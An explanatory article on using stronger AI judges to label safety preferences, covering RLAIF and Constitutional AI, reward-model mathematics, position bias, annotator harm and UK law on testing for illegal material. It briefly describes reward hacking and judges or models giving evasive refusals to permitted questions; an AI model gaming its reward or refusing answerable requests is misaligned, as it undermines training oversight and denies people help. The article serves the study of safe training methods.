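# Using a stronger AI model to judge harmful content that human annotators cannot safely evaluate

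## What a safety preference is and how an AI judge gives one

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text in reply, called a response. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to avoid harmful responses. In much of that training, someone reads two responses to the same prompt and records which one is safer, and the model learns from many thousands of these records.

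Some responses are too distressing for an ordinary annotator to read, too dangerous to pass around, or illegal to possess. Developers can have another language model, usually a more capable one, compare these responses instead.

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A safety preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is safer. The judge is the language model that compares or scores responses for safety.

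### Safer, harmful and more helpful

Asking which of two responses is safer is different from asking whether a response is harmful or which response is more helpful. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had annotators answer each question separately. The dataset contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, each labeled safe or unsafe, and 166,800 comparisons, including some that record helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

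In one example, a user asks how to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses describe methods of attack. The annotators marked both as unsafe and severely harmful, but they still judged the first more helpful and the second safer. A response labeled "safer" can therefore still be one that no developer would want a model to give.

In other pairs, neither response is harmful. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that so many responses were equally safe that ranking them was difficult. To test their finished models for harmlessness, the researchers had people rate each response on its own as harmless or harmful.

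Helpfulness conflicts with safety when the request itself is dangerous. Ji and colleagues' annotation guidelines give the example of bomb-making instructions, which become less safe as they become more accurate and complete. On ordinary requests, the two qualities may have little to do with each other. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares clinicians' choices between medical answers with the safety ratings the same clinicians gave those answers. In 46.0% of 5,162 comparisons, the clinicians rated the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. They rated it strictly lower in only 4.0% of all comparisons, so most of these cases were ties, and the clinicians were choosing on other grounds. Developers who want safety labels therefore have to ask about safety specifically.

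Which response counts as safer depends on how the instructions define the word. Refusals are usually the hard case. The annotation rules in *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from the same project family, rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. They count a flat refusal as safe, but rank an answer with advice, facts and legal or moral guidance as safer. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had at first asked annotators to choose the more harmless response, and they suspect that this rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". They later told the people testing their models to prefer, between equally harmless responses, the one that explained its objection. The same pair of responses can get opposite labels under the old and new instructions, whether a person or an AI judge compares them.

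### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard way to use preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. RLHF starts from a model that has already learned from examples of good responses, and has three steps.

First, the model generates two responses to each prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Bai and colleagues say this usually requires tens of thousands of comparison labels or more.

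The second step is to fit a reward model, which is a language model with its output changed from text to a single number. The number is a score for a response, and the scores have to account for the choices people made. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rank chess players from their wins and losses. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

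P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the dataset. Lambert notes that most preference tuning still uses this form.

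The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the result. A reward model trained only on comparisons therefore has no natural zero separating safe from unsafe. Ji and colleagues gave their harmlessness model one by also training it on the safe and unsafe labels. Its zero then fell close to the boundary human raters drew between safe and unsafe responses.

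In the third step the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its scores rise. Left to itself, this process can drift towards odd text that scores well and reads badly, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, the policy maximises

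(1 − β) × score − β × (divergence from the starting model),

with β set at 0.05. The divergence is a standard measure (Kullback-Leibler) of how far apart two probability distributions are.

### Putting a judge in the annotator's place

Replacing people with a judge changes only the first step. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to generate 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, kept human labels for helpfulness, and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

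Lee and colleagues set out the labelling procedure in detail. The judge receives a single block of text with up to four parts:

1. Instructions that describe the task, either in a sentence or at the length of a human annotator's handbook.
2. Optionally, a few worked examples with the right answer filled in.
3. The prompt and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2.
4. A closing line such as "Preferred Response=", which leaves the judge to supply the next word.

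A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the developer can get the judge's preference by looking up the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaling them to add up to one. The result is a soft label, such as [0.6, 0.4], which records which response the judge preferred and how strongly. A hard label would round this to [1, 0]. Bai and colleagues used the letters (A) and (B) in the same way, and drew one of 16 written principles at random for each comparison. One principle begins, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?"

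Small choices in the prompt's wording affect the judge's answer and how to interpret it. The harmlessness prompt in Lee and colleagues' study asks for the *most harmful* response, so the other response is the one to reward. A judge may also refuse to answer because its developers trained it to avoid harmful material. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) tries to prevent this by instructing the judge to "output a choice instead of 'I can't assist'". Its prompt also tells the judge to choose the more helpful response when both are equally harmless, so what looks like a pure safety label partly reflects helpfulness.

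The developer can have the judge write out its reasoning first, then append that reasoning to the prompt and read off the probabilities. Evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Bai and colleagues found that reasoning clearly improved larger models' accuracy on 438 test comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues got their best agreement with human labels, 72.1%, from two worked examples and no reasoning. Reasoning without examples gave 70.6%, against 69.4% for the instruction alone. These differences of a few points, on models from 2022 and 2023, are weak evidence about current judges.

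AI judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the list. Lee and colleagues ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time, and counted how often the judge picked the same *position* both times. When Google's PaLM 2 models judged pairs of summaries, the largest did this in 18% of comparisons, the next largest in 21% and the smallest in 56%. The largest model tended to favour the first response, while the two smaller ones tended to favour the second.

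Newer models have the same problem. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 when the judge had to choose a winner. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 samples. It chose whichever response came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall lean toward either position. All of these figures come from judging summaries, so the rates for harmful content may differ.

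The usual remedy is to average the two runs. This cancels a consistent bias toward one position, but it requires a second run for every label and can create false ties. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, response A gets 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in the other. The average is 0.5, the same label as for a pair that the judge found equally safe. *SPA-VL* (2024), a safety dataset for models that read images as well as text, instead kept a label only if the judge chose the same response in both orders. This removes the false ties, but it probably also removes many pairs that are close in safety, where order is most likely to change the judge's choice. When the judge, GPT-4V, refused to compare a pair because it was harmful, *SPA-VL* used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. Some of the worst material in the dataset therefore has labels from a different model than the rest.

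*ContraSafe-VL* (2026) is a current example of the procedure. The researchers collected nine responses to each of 53,101 queries and had a strong model, Qwen3.5-397B, compare pairs of responses in both orders, judging harmlessness and helpfulness separately. They trained a reward model on each set of verdicts, scored all nine responses with both reward models, and labeled the one with the highest weighted total "chosen". They picked the rejected response at random from the other eight. The final label therefore reflects both safety and helpfulness, and the judge may never have compared the two responses directly.

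An evaluator can also judge a single response instead of comparing a pair. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which the evaluator scores a response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

### A worked example

A mild example is the prompt "How can I reach the top of a tall bookcase?" Response A suggests a stepladder on a level floor. Response B suggests standing on a chair on top of a table. The numbers below are invented.

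In the first run, A is number 1, and the instruction is to choose the safer response. The judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words. Dividing each of the two probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B.

In the second run, B is number 1. The judge gives "1" a probability of 0.27 and "2" a probability of 0.63, which rescale to 0.30 for B and 0.70 for A. A gets the higher probability in both runs, but each response's probability is a little higher when it comes first. The average for A is (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80, so the soft label is [0.8, 0.2].

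The reward model now scores both responses. With a soft label, its loss on this pair is

−[0.8 × log σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.2 × log σ(r_B − r_A)].

If r_A is 1.0 and r_B is 0.5, the gap is 0.5, the reward model's own probability for A is 0.62, and the loss is 0.574. The table gives the loss for this gap and two wider ones, next to the loss from a hard label of [1, 0].

| Score gap (r_A − r_B) | Reward model's probability for A | Loss, soft label | Loss, hard label |
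|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.574 | 0.474 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.649 | 0.049 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is 1.39, where the reward model's probability matches the judge's 0.80. The loss rises if the gap widens further. With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels, which are probabilities, gave much better results than hard labels of 0 or 1. But when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it usually ended by naming a winner, and the probabilities it then gave were close to 0 or 1. The team therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. With a label of 60%, the loss is lowest when the two responses' scores differ by only 0.41. Without the limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

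### What "stronger" means

A stronger judge usually means a model more capable than the policy it labels for. In Lee and colleagues' main experiments, the largest PaLM 2 model judged responses for a policy built on the smallest. But the method does not require this gap. Lee and colleagues also tried a judge the same size as the policy, and in one helpfulness test the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

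The claim that an AI judge is stronger than the human annotators is separate and harder to establish. On summaries, Lee and colleagues' best judge agreed with human choices 78% of the time, while an earlier study found that humans agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time on that dataset. But the 78% comes only from pairs on which the annotators were highly confident, which are presumably easier. Agreement with humans is also a flawed measure of whether the judge is stronger, because it counts an error against the judge when the judge is right and the person is wrong.

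Some judges are also stronger than others. On the same summaries, the three sizes of PaLM 2 agreed with people 78.0%, 73.8% and 62.7% of the time. A judge may have one of these advantages and lack the others. For example, a mid-sized model can be much stronger than a small policy and still be worse than a trained annotator at spotting a subtle threat.

A judge of this kind is a general-purpose model that follows the developer's instructions. A guard classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is trained only to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Ji and colleagues trained their own version, which also grades severity as minor, moderate or severe. It sorted safe from unsafe with 93% accuracy on their evaluation data, against 88% for Llama Guard 2. These labels are useful for blocking content, but often can't be used to rank a pair of responses. In the database example, both responses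 were unsafe and severe, so even a perfect classifier would give them identical labels. Under their guidelines, annotators are asked to rank responses even when both are at the same level of harm.

### Two kinds of edge case

An edge case can be ambiguous or severe. In an ambiguous case, it is hard to tell whether there is any harm. For example, someone who asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key may have lost the key or may want to read a colleague's papers, and the request would be worded the same either way. Some careful annotators will prefer a response that explains the method, and others will prefer one that suggests calling a locksmith. Adding more annotators shows how opinion is divided but doesn't necessarily settle which response is safer.

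A severe case may leave no doubt about the harm. Suppose a user asks for help making a dangerous virus spread more easily. Everyone would call a working response harmful, but a developer with two partial responses still needs to know which gives more real help. That question has a right answer, but very few people are in a position to give it, because telling the responses apart takes a specialist and each additional reader adds risk.

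The two can coincide, as when a virology student asks a question that would also interest an attacker. Ordinary annotation tends to leave out such material. Ji and colleagues' handbook lists questions that need expert knowledge of fields such as coding, finance or physics as "unmarkable". If annotators withdraw a pair for that reason, there is no human label to check a judge against.

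## Why some material is unsafe for people to evaluate

Harmful material can injure the annotator who reads it, be illegal, or reveal dangerous or classified information. A single response can raise all of these problems, and solving one rarely solves the others. Counselling may help an annotator who has read descriptions of torture, but it does not make an illegal image legal. An annotator can also learn a working recipe for a nerve agent without being distressed by it. An AI judge can read the material instead in each case, but the developer still has to create and store the responses before the judge can compare them.

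### Injury to the reader

Most of the evidence on injury comes from content moderators, who decide whether online posts break a platform's rules or the law. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that works for the entertainment industry.

Ten questions measured the moderators' psychological distress over the past week on a scale from 0 to 40. About a quarter (24.4%) had moderate to severe distress, and a third scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. Their average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in an earlier sample of 535 adults from the general population. The moderators also rated 17 statements about secondary trauma, which is trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering.

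Forty-six of the moderators said they saw distressing content every day. They scored higher on both scales than colleagues who saw such content less often, with age, sex, location and time in the job held constant.

| Daily exposure compared with | Extra distress, in points (95% interval) | Extra secondary trauma, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly or monthly exposure | 4.5 (0.6 to 8.4) | 8.7 (2.5 to 14.9) |
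| Less frequent exposure | 4.7 (1.1 to 8.3) | 8.9 (3.2 to 14.6) |

Almost all of the difference in scores is between moderators who saw distressing content daily and those who saw it less often. Moderators who saw it weekly or monthly scored about the same as those who saw it more rarely, but the groups are small, and the survey could have missed a modest difference between these two.

The survey does not prove that daily exposure caused the distress. Everyone answered only once, so nobody can tell from the data whether a moderator's distress rose after the exposure began. The exposure question also asked about content that moderators themselves found distressing. Someone who is already anxious may count more of the day's posts as distressing and also score higher on the distress questions. Moderators also see images and video, and over a third of this group had encountered CSAM, whereas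 a person comparing a language model's responses usually reads only text.

Distress also varies among moderators. Sixteen of the 46 moderators with daily exposure scored in the healthy or low range for distress. Half of those who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Spence and DeMarco suggest that the company's wellbeing service, which is tailored to moderators' work, may explain this. Still, the overall results match earlier anonymous surveys by the same research group, in which 34.6% of moderators had moderate to severe distress. The moderators in those surveys were older on average, had done the job for longer and mostly lived in other parts of the world.

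The best-known case of people being harmed by reading text comes from AI training. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing firm Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. They said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one described recurring visions after reading an account of abuse. They also said that counselling was rare and unhelpful, which Sama disputed. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned.

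OpenAI used those labels to train a classifier that detects toxic text. Producing them involved much the same reading as labeling safety preferences does. The four interviews are good evidence that text alone can cause lasting distress, at least at that pace and with that little support, but they are too few to establish how common such injuries are.

Red-teamers, whom developers pay to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, face a further strain because they have to write some of the abuse themselves. Sachin Pendse and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that playing a malicious person for hours can cause its own kind of harm. They compare the work to that of actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, and suggest borrowing protections from those professions. They argue by analogy and do not report how often red-teamers are harmed.

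Press reports from 2025 suggest that conditions in AI labelling were still uneven. In September, a Texas woman who rated answers from Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic told *The Guardian* that nobody had warned her about distressing content or asked her to sign a consent form. The same month, *Business Insider* reported on more than 30 current and former workers at xAI. Twelve said they had come across sexually explicit material, including users' requests for AI-made CSAM. Such reports overrepresent people with complaints, so they show that bad conditions exist but not how typical they are.

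### Material the law forbids

UK law prohibits creating, possessing or distributing sexual images of children, and the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that this includes images made with AI. This makes safety testing legally dangerous, because a developer who tests whether its image model will produce CSAM creates an illegal image if the safeguards fail.

In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the minister Hanson (2025) acknowledged that companies testing for such material are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". He added that developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked.

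Preference labelling has the same problem. The policy learns little about what to avoid from a comparison between two refusals, so useful pairs include at least one harmful response. For CSAM, possessing that response may be a crime.

The law covers some text as well as images. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it is an offence to possess an item containing advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. A chatbot's answer to a request for grooming techniques could plausibly be such an item once someone saves it. It is less clear whether fiction and general discussion count, and a developer would need a lawyer to advise on what the offence covers.

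These laws can also affect contractors. According to Perrigo, Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI in early 2022, and delivered a sample batch of 1,400. Some were in the category OpenAI used for child sexual abuse. OpenAI told *Time* that it had never intended anyone to collect images in that category. Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI soon after delivering the batch.

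Parliament has since created a way to permit testing. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. The list covers indecent images of children, extreme pornography, intimate images shared or created without consent, and the possession of advice on abusing children.

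Before anyone can be authorised under the Act, a minister has to draft regulations and Parliament has to approve them. The Secretary of State then authorises particular organisations or people and can attach conditions, charge fees or withdraw the authorisation. A tester who breaks the conditions may face a fine, if the regulations make that an offence. Until a developer has been through this process, section 111 does not protect its staff.

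The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that so much is left to regulations because AI changes quickly, the conditions will be technical, and the list of testers may need to change at short notice. The government also wanted a way to punish authorised testers who ignored the safety rules. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the testers could include technology companies and child safety charities, and the memorandum adds that they could be civil servants. In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards".

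The defence covers testing, but it may not cover labelling. The Act permits activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or investigating whether someone made or adapted it to do so. It does not mention training. A developer could probably use an authorised test to check whether its safeguards work. It is much less clear that it could keep the illegal outputs, have a person or a model rank them, and train a reward model on the rankings. A cautious developer would look for lawful substitutes instead.

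A separate part of the Act creates a new offence of making, adapting or possessing a program for generating CSAM. This offence was not yet in force in the version of the Act dated 25 August 2026. The UK government says the offence is aimed at offenders who tune models to produce abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers. But safety researchers sometimes remove a model's safeguards to collect bad examples, and doing so for this kind of material could bring them close to the conduct the offence describes. The testing power also covers this offence, so that authorised organisations can hold such a program and find out what it can do.

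An AI judge does little to remove the legal barrier, because the relevant offences concern creating, possessing and sharing material, and the developer has usually created and stored the responses before the judge evaluates them. The judge only reduces the number of people who need access to the responses.

Permission to test does not protect the tester from harm. The government planned to have a group of experts design the safeguards, and PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the group's tasks include supporting researchers "who could be emotionally affected by the testing process". This implies that people will still see some of this material.

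### Dangerous and classified knowledge

Some responses are dangerous because the reader may learn from them. An annotator who compares two partial answers about making a virus spread more easily has to understand both. The label adds to the danger because anyone with access to the dataset can see which answer is more accurate. Thousands of such comparisons, with expert explanations, would be useful to an attacker.

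Specialists who already know the material learn less from each pair of answers, but they are scarce and expensive. The developer also has to trust each specialist with a collection of answers that may be more dangerous together than any one of them alone.

Only people with the right clearance can legally see classified information, and a developer without clearance might not know which of its model's answers are correct. In the United States, information about nuclear weapon design can count as restricted even if a private person works it out independently. This is partly why Anthropic worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to build its classifier for nuclear questions.

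An AI judge can compare two answers without another person learning dangerous information. But a judge that can tell a working method from a broken one must contain some of that information. The developer therefore trades the risk of a careless or malicious annotator for the risk that someone steals or misuses the judge.

### The argument for an AI judge

The case for replacing annotators on grounds of injury has three premises:

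1. Reading harmful material injures people.
2. Nobody can judge which of two responses is safer without reading them.
3. An AI judge can do the reading, which removes the exposure.

The conclusion that developers should give this material to an AI judge also depends on the assumptions that no milder remedy would work as well and that the judge's labels are good enough to train on. A developer could accept all three premises and still prefer human annotators if the judge made too many mistakes.

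#### How much exposure is too much

The evidence that distressing material harms the people who evaluate it is reasonably good for those who see it every day and weak for those who see it occasionally. This difference matters because employers can change how much of it people see.

A developer with ten annotators reviewing severe material every working day could instead spread the work over fifty annotators, each doing it one day a week. Five times as many people would see the material, but Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content that often had scores close to those of moderators who saw it less often. If daily exposure caused the higher scores, rotation could prevent much of the harm without an AI judge. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating content types and requiring breaks. However, their survey measured how often people saw distressing content, not how bad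 it was, and a single reading of the worst material may be enough to do harm.

Warnings seem to do little by themselves. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) pooled experiments on content warnings and found that the warnings made people more anxious beforehand and no less upset afterwards. A warning is more useful if the reader can then decline the task. When Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), they warned them about the content, told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk, and paid for time instead of setting quotas. Paying for time is important because annotators who lose pay by skipping a pair have little choice about reading it.

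When annotators can opt out, the material that most of them decline goes to the few who accept it. This increases those annotators' exposure and gives their opinions more weight in the labels. The labels may then be biased, because people who can tolerate descriptions of abuse may not judge them as other people would.

Support after exposure has had mixed results. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma than those who did not, but the two groups did not differ significantly in distress or general wellbeing. This comparison may understate the benefit, because people in distress have more reason to seek help. Most moderators (60.6%) said the services made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought their mental health had improved. Moderators who worried about confidentiality had higher distress and more secondary trauma,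 so a service run by the employer may not reach some people who need it.

The most encouraging results come from TaskUs, a large outsourcing company. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 full-time moderators at the company whose main job was to review highly graphic material. TaskUs screens applicants for psychological risk, explains the work before hiring them, and pays them to attend regular sessions on coping with stress. Average secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months of the job and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months, on a scale from 10 to 50 where scores up to 22 are low. Over the same period, resilience fell slightly and burnout rose slightly.

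The study had no comparison group, so its results are hard to interpret. Only 131 of the 311 moderators were in the last round, and the researchers do not know whether the others had resigned, joined too late or chosen not to answer. If the most distressed moderators tended to leave, the average would stay level even as individuals got worse. Among the 131 who completed every round, the score rose from 20.2 to 21.2, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also work for TaskUs. The study makes it plausible, but cannot show, that selection, preparation and paid support keep average harm low.

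#### Whether a person has to read everything

People can judge some material without looking at it. The UK government describes a system at the British border that compares the files on a traveller's phone with a police database of known abuse images. If it finds a match, the officer gets an alert without seeing the image. But the system misses any image not already in the database. A language model writes a new response each time, so such matching is little help to an annotator.

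Annotators can also avoid reading some of the material. If one response opens with a clear refusal and the other with the first step of a method, the safer one is usually obvious within a few lines. This doesn't work when both responses are unsafe, or when a response refuses at first and then gives the information anyway.

Employers can blur images or remove their colour. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. They randomly assigned 309 people to review the same 32 images in full colour, in grey or blurred. Twenty-four of the images were disturbing, including images of dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals. Anxiety rose and mood worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. The groups also had similar numbers of intrusive memories during a reading task afterwards.

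In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and 70 percent chose the unmodified images. Those who chose blur or grey became just as anxious as the rest, possibly because people imagine what they cannot see. In the first experiment, the blurred group reported putting close to the maximum effort into imagining the missing details.

Few of these participants had ever worked as moderators, and each took part in a single session of about 35 minutes, so the result may not carry over to months of daily work. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier study in which working moderators used each format for two weeks. Grey images improved their positive mood and blurred ones lowered it, but neither changed their negative mood. The moderators also found the blur frustrating.

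Text has no real equivalent of blurring an image. If a model summarised each response in neutral language and the annotator saw only the summaries, the annotator's verdict would depend on what the model left out, and the model would already be doing much of the judging. So for most difficult text, a person has to read it to give an independent opinion.

#### What exposure remains

An AI judge spares people from exposure only to the pairs it handles alone. People still have to write its instructions, test them on real examples, check a sample of its verdicts, and deal with the pairs it refuses to compare or judges with low confidence.

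The pairs that an AI judge passes to people are likely to be worse than average. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100,000 pairs, of which 5,000 are severe, and 20 annotators share them equally, so each reads 250 severe pairs. The developer then brings in an AI judge, which passes 2,000 pairs, half of them severe, to two specialists, who also share them equally. The total number of severe pairs that people read falls from 5,000 to 1,000, but each specialist reads 500, twice as many as each annotator did before.

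Whether that is an improvement depends on how the developer assigns the 1,000 severe pairs. If the only concern is injury to annotators, it can share the pairs among all 20, who would then read 50 each. If the pairs are illegal to distribute or contain dangerous knowledge, it has to keep them with the two specialists. Combining an AI judge with a rotation of annotators therefore works well for distressing text, but much less well for material that few people are allowed to see.

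Spence and DeMarco make a similar objection to AI filters on online platforms, saying their benefit is limited because moderators still have to review whatever the software flags. The objection is weaker for training data, because a developer can delete a pair that no one wants to read, while a platform has to decide what to do with every flagged post. But deleting the hardest pairs leaves the policy with no labels for the kind of request that caused the difficulty.

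People can also be exposed to harmful material before labelling starts, when they write prompts meant to provoke it. Bai and colleagues used a model to label their comparisons, so no annotator had to rank the new responses. A model also wrote most of the prompts, but people had written 42,496 of them while trying to provoke harmful responses from an earlier model. Developers can now have models write all the prompts, but they then need another way to find out what real users ask.

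So the third premise is true only if it means that a judge greatly reduces the total amount of harmful material that people read, because some people still have to read some of it.

### The reasons developers give

Developers cite exposure as a reason for using AI judges, but rarely as the only one. *Constitutional AI*, by Bai and colleagues, lists four motives: to study how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, to get fewer evasive answers, to make the model's principles easier to inspect, and to avoid collecting new human labels whenever the objective changed. It does not list protecting annotators from harmful content. Five months later, Anthropic gave that reason more weight in *Claude's Constitution* (2023), a post for the general public. The first drawback of human feedback it mentions is that people may have to interact with disturbing outputs, followed by the difficulty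 of keeping up as models produce more and longer responses, and the time and money required.

In August 2023, OpenAI similarly proposed using GPT-4 to moderate content, saying it would speed up policy changes and relieve the mental burden on human moderators. Lee and colleagues at Google wrote mainly about cost, estimating that labelling with a language model was more than ten times cheaper than paying people.

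Developers' public statements are weak evidence of their motives, since concern for workers sounds better than saving money. The material they give the judge is better evidence. A developer that mainly wanted to protect people would give the judge the most distressing material first and keep human annotators for everything else. Bai and colleagues fit this pattern, using AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, although their stated motives would explain the split equally well. Lee and colleagues also used their judge to compare summaries of ordinary Reddit posts, which posed little risk to annotators. *ContraSafe-VL* used the judge to assess both helpfulness and harmlessness for all the pairs it compared, which suggests that the volume of work mattered more than the distress it might cause annotators.

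A developer that mainly wants to save money has a reason to cut specialist review of even a small sample of severe pairs first, because specialists cost the most per label. Concern about exposure is a reason to keep the sample small and protect the reader well, but not to drop the check. Without that check, the developer has no independent way of knowing whether the judge gets these cases right.

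## How a judge's verdicts are used in training

Developers have used judges' verdicts as labels for a reward model, as rewards during policy training, as a first opinion for annotators, and as a filter to remove bad training examples. People still read harmful text in each design, but at a different point in the process.

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues set out to train a harmless model without any human labels for harm. They call their 16 written principles a "constitution" and admit they chose them in a fairly ad hoc way.

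The first stage of training uses no judge. The researchers started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They then told the model to list what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The rewritten answer warns that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The model criticised and rewrote its answer four times for each prompt, with a principle drawn at random each time. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

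The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were usually less harmful. Large models did about as well when they rewrote their answers without criticizing them first.

In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and the judge chose between them. The researchers mixed these harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful response. They trained one reward model on the mixture, so its score reflects a trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, and then used that score to train the policy.

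Crowdworkers tested the results by talking with two models at a time and choosing between their responses at every turn. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. They judged the models trained on AI labels to be clearly more harmless than those trained on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness.

Part of this advantage probably comes from the change in instructions about evasive answers. The human labels were collected before the change, while the judge's principles matched the new instructions, which the crowdworkers in the final test also followed. New human labels might have closed some of the gap. The experiment is better evidence that a judge can adopt new instructions quickly than that it judges harm better than people do.

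The judge in this experiment came from the same series of models as the policy and was not a stronger model. It usually had no safety training. On the 438 test comparisons described earlier, even the largest judge, with 52 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a reward model trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues expected larger models to match it.

The method could still work because judging is easier than answering. The judge had two finished responses and a written principle, while the policy had to write a response with no principle to consult. A model may recognize that burglary tips are worse than a refusal long before it reliably refuses to give them. This advantage shrinks when the harm is hard to see. If neither model knows which of two laboratory methods would work, comparing them doesn't help much.

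Nobody had to read the AI-labelled pairs, but people still read harmful text. People had written some of the prompts, and crowdworkers later tried to provoke the finished models. Bai and colleagues hoped that developers might eventually do without "an army of human red teamers". They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release a model that people have not observed closely.

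### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, so its results could not show whether AI labels work as well as human ones. Lee and colleagues tested this more directly. They took a public Anthropic dataset of more than 40,000 pairs of responses, in which people had marked the safer response in each pair, and had PaLM 2 Large judge the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a policy against each. The policies and reward models were all PaLM 2 Extra-Small, so the judge was stronger than both.

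People then rated the policies' responses as harmless or harmful, with three raters for each response. They rated 88% of responses harmless for the policy trained on AI labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels, and 64% for the starting model. Longer responses can sway raters, so the researchers also estimated the rates at equal length. The gap hardly changed, with 91% for the policy trained on AI labels and 78% for the one trained on human labels.

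Lee and colleagues tested both reward models on human choices that neither had been trained on. The model trained on human labels matched 72.1% of them and the one trained on AI labels matched 69.7%, so this test does not suggest that each AI label was better than the human label it replaced.

This check somewhat favours the human labels, because the unseen choices came from the same source and probably reflect the same habits and mistakes. It also counts every pair equally, while the harmless rate depends mostly on pairs where one response is harmful and the other is not. The invented figures below show how a reward model could score worse on the first measure and still produce a safer policy.

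| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Matches, human-label reward model | Matches, AI-label reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful response, one harmless | 40 | 32 | 38 |
| Two responses about equally safe | 60 | 40 | 32 |
| All pairs | 100 | 72 | 70 |

In this example, the AI-label reward model does worse overall but makes fewer mistakes on the pairs that matter most for safety. Nobody has shown that this happened in the study. The judge may instead have been more consistent than a large group of annotators, which would give the reward model a clearer rule to learn. In the same study's work on summaries, the less accurate of two reward models produced the better policy, so accuracy on single pairs only loosely predicts the result of training.

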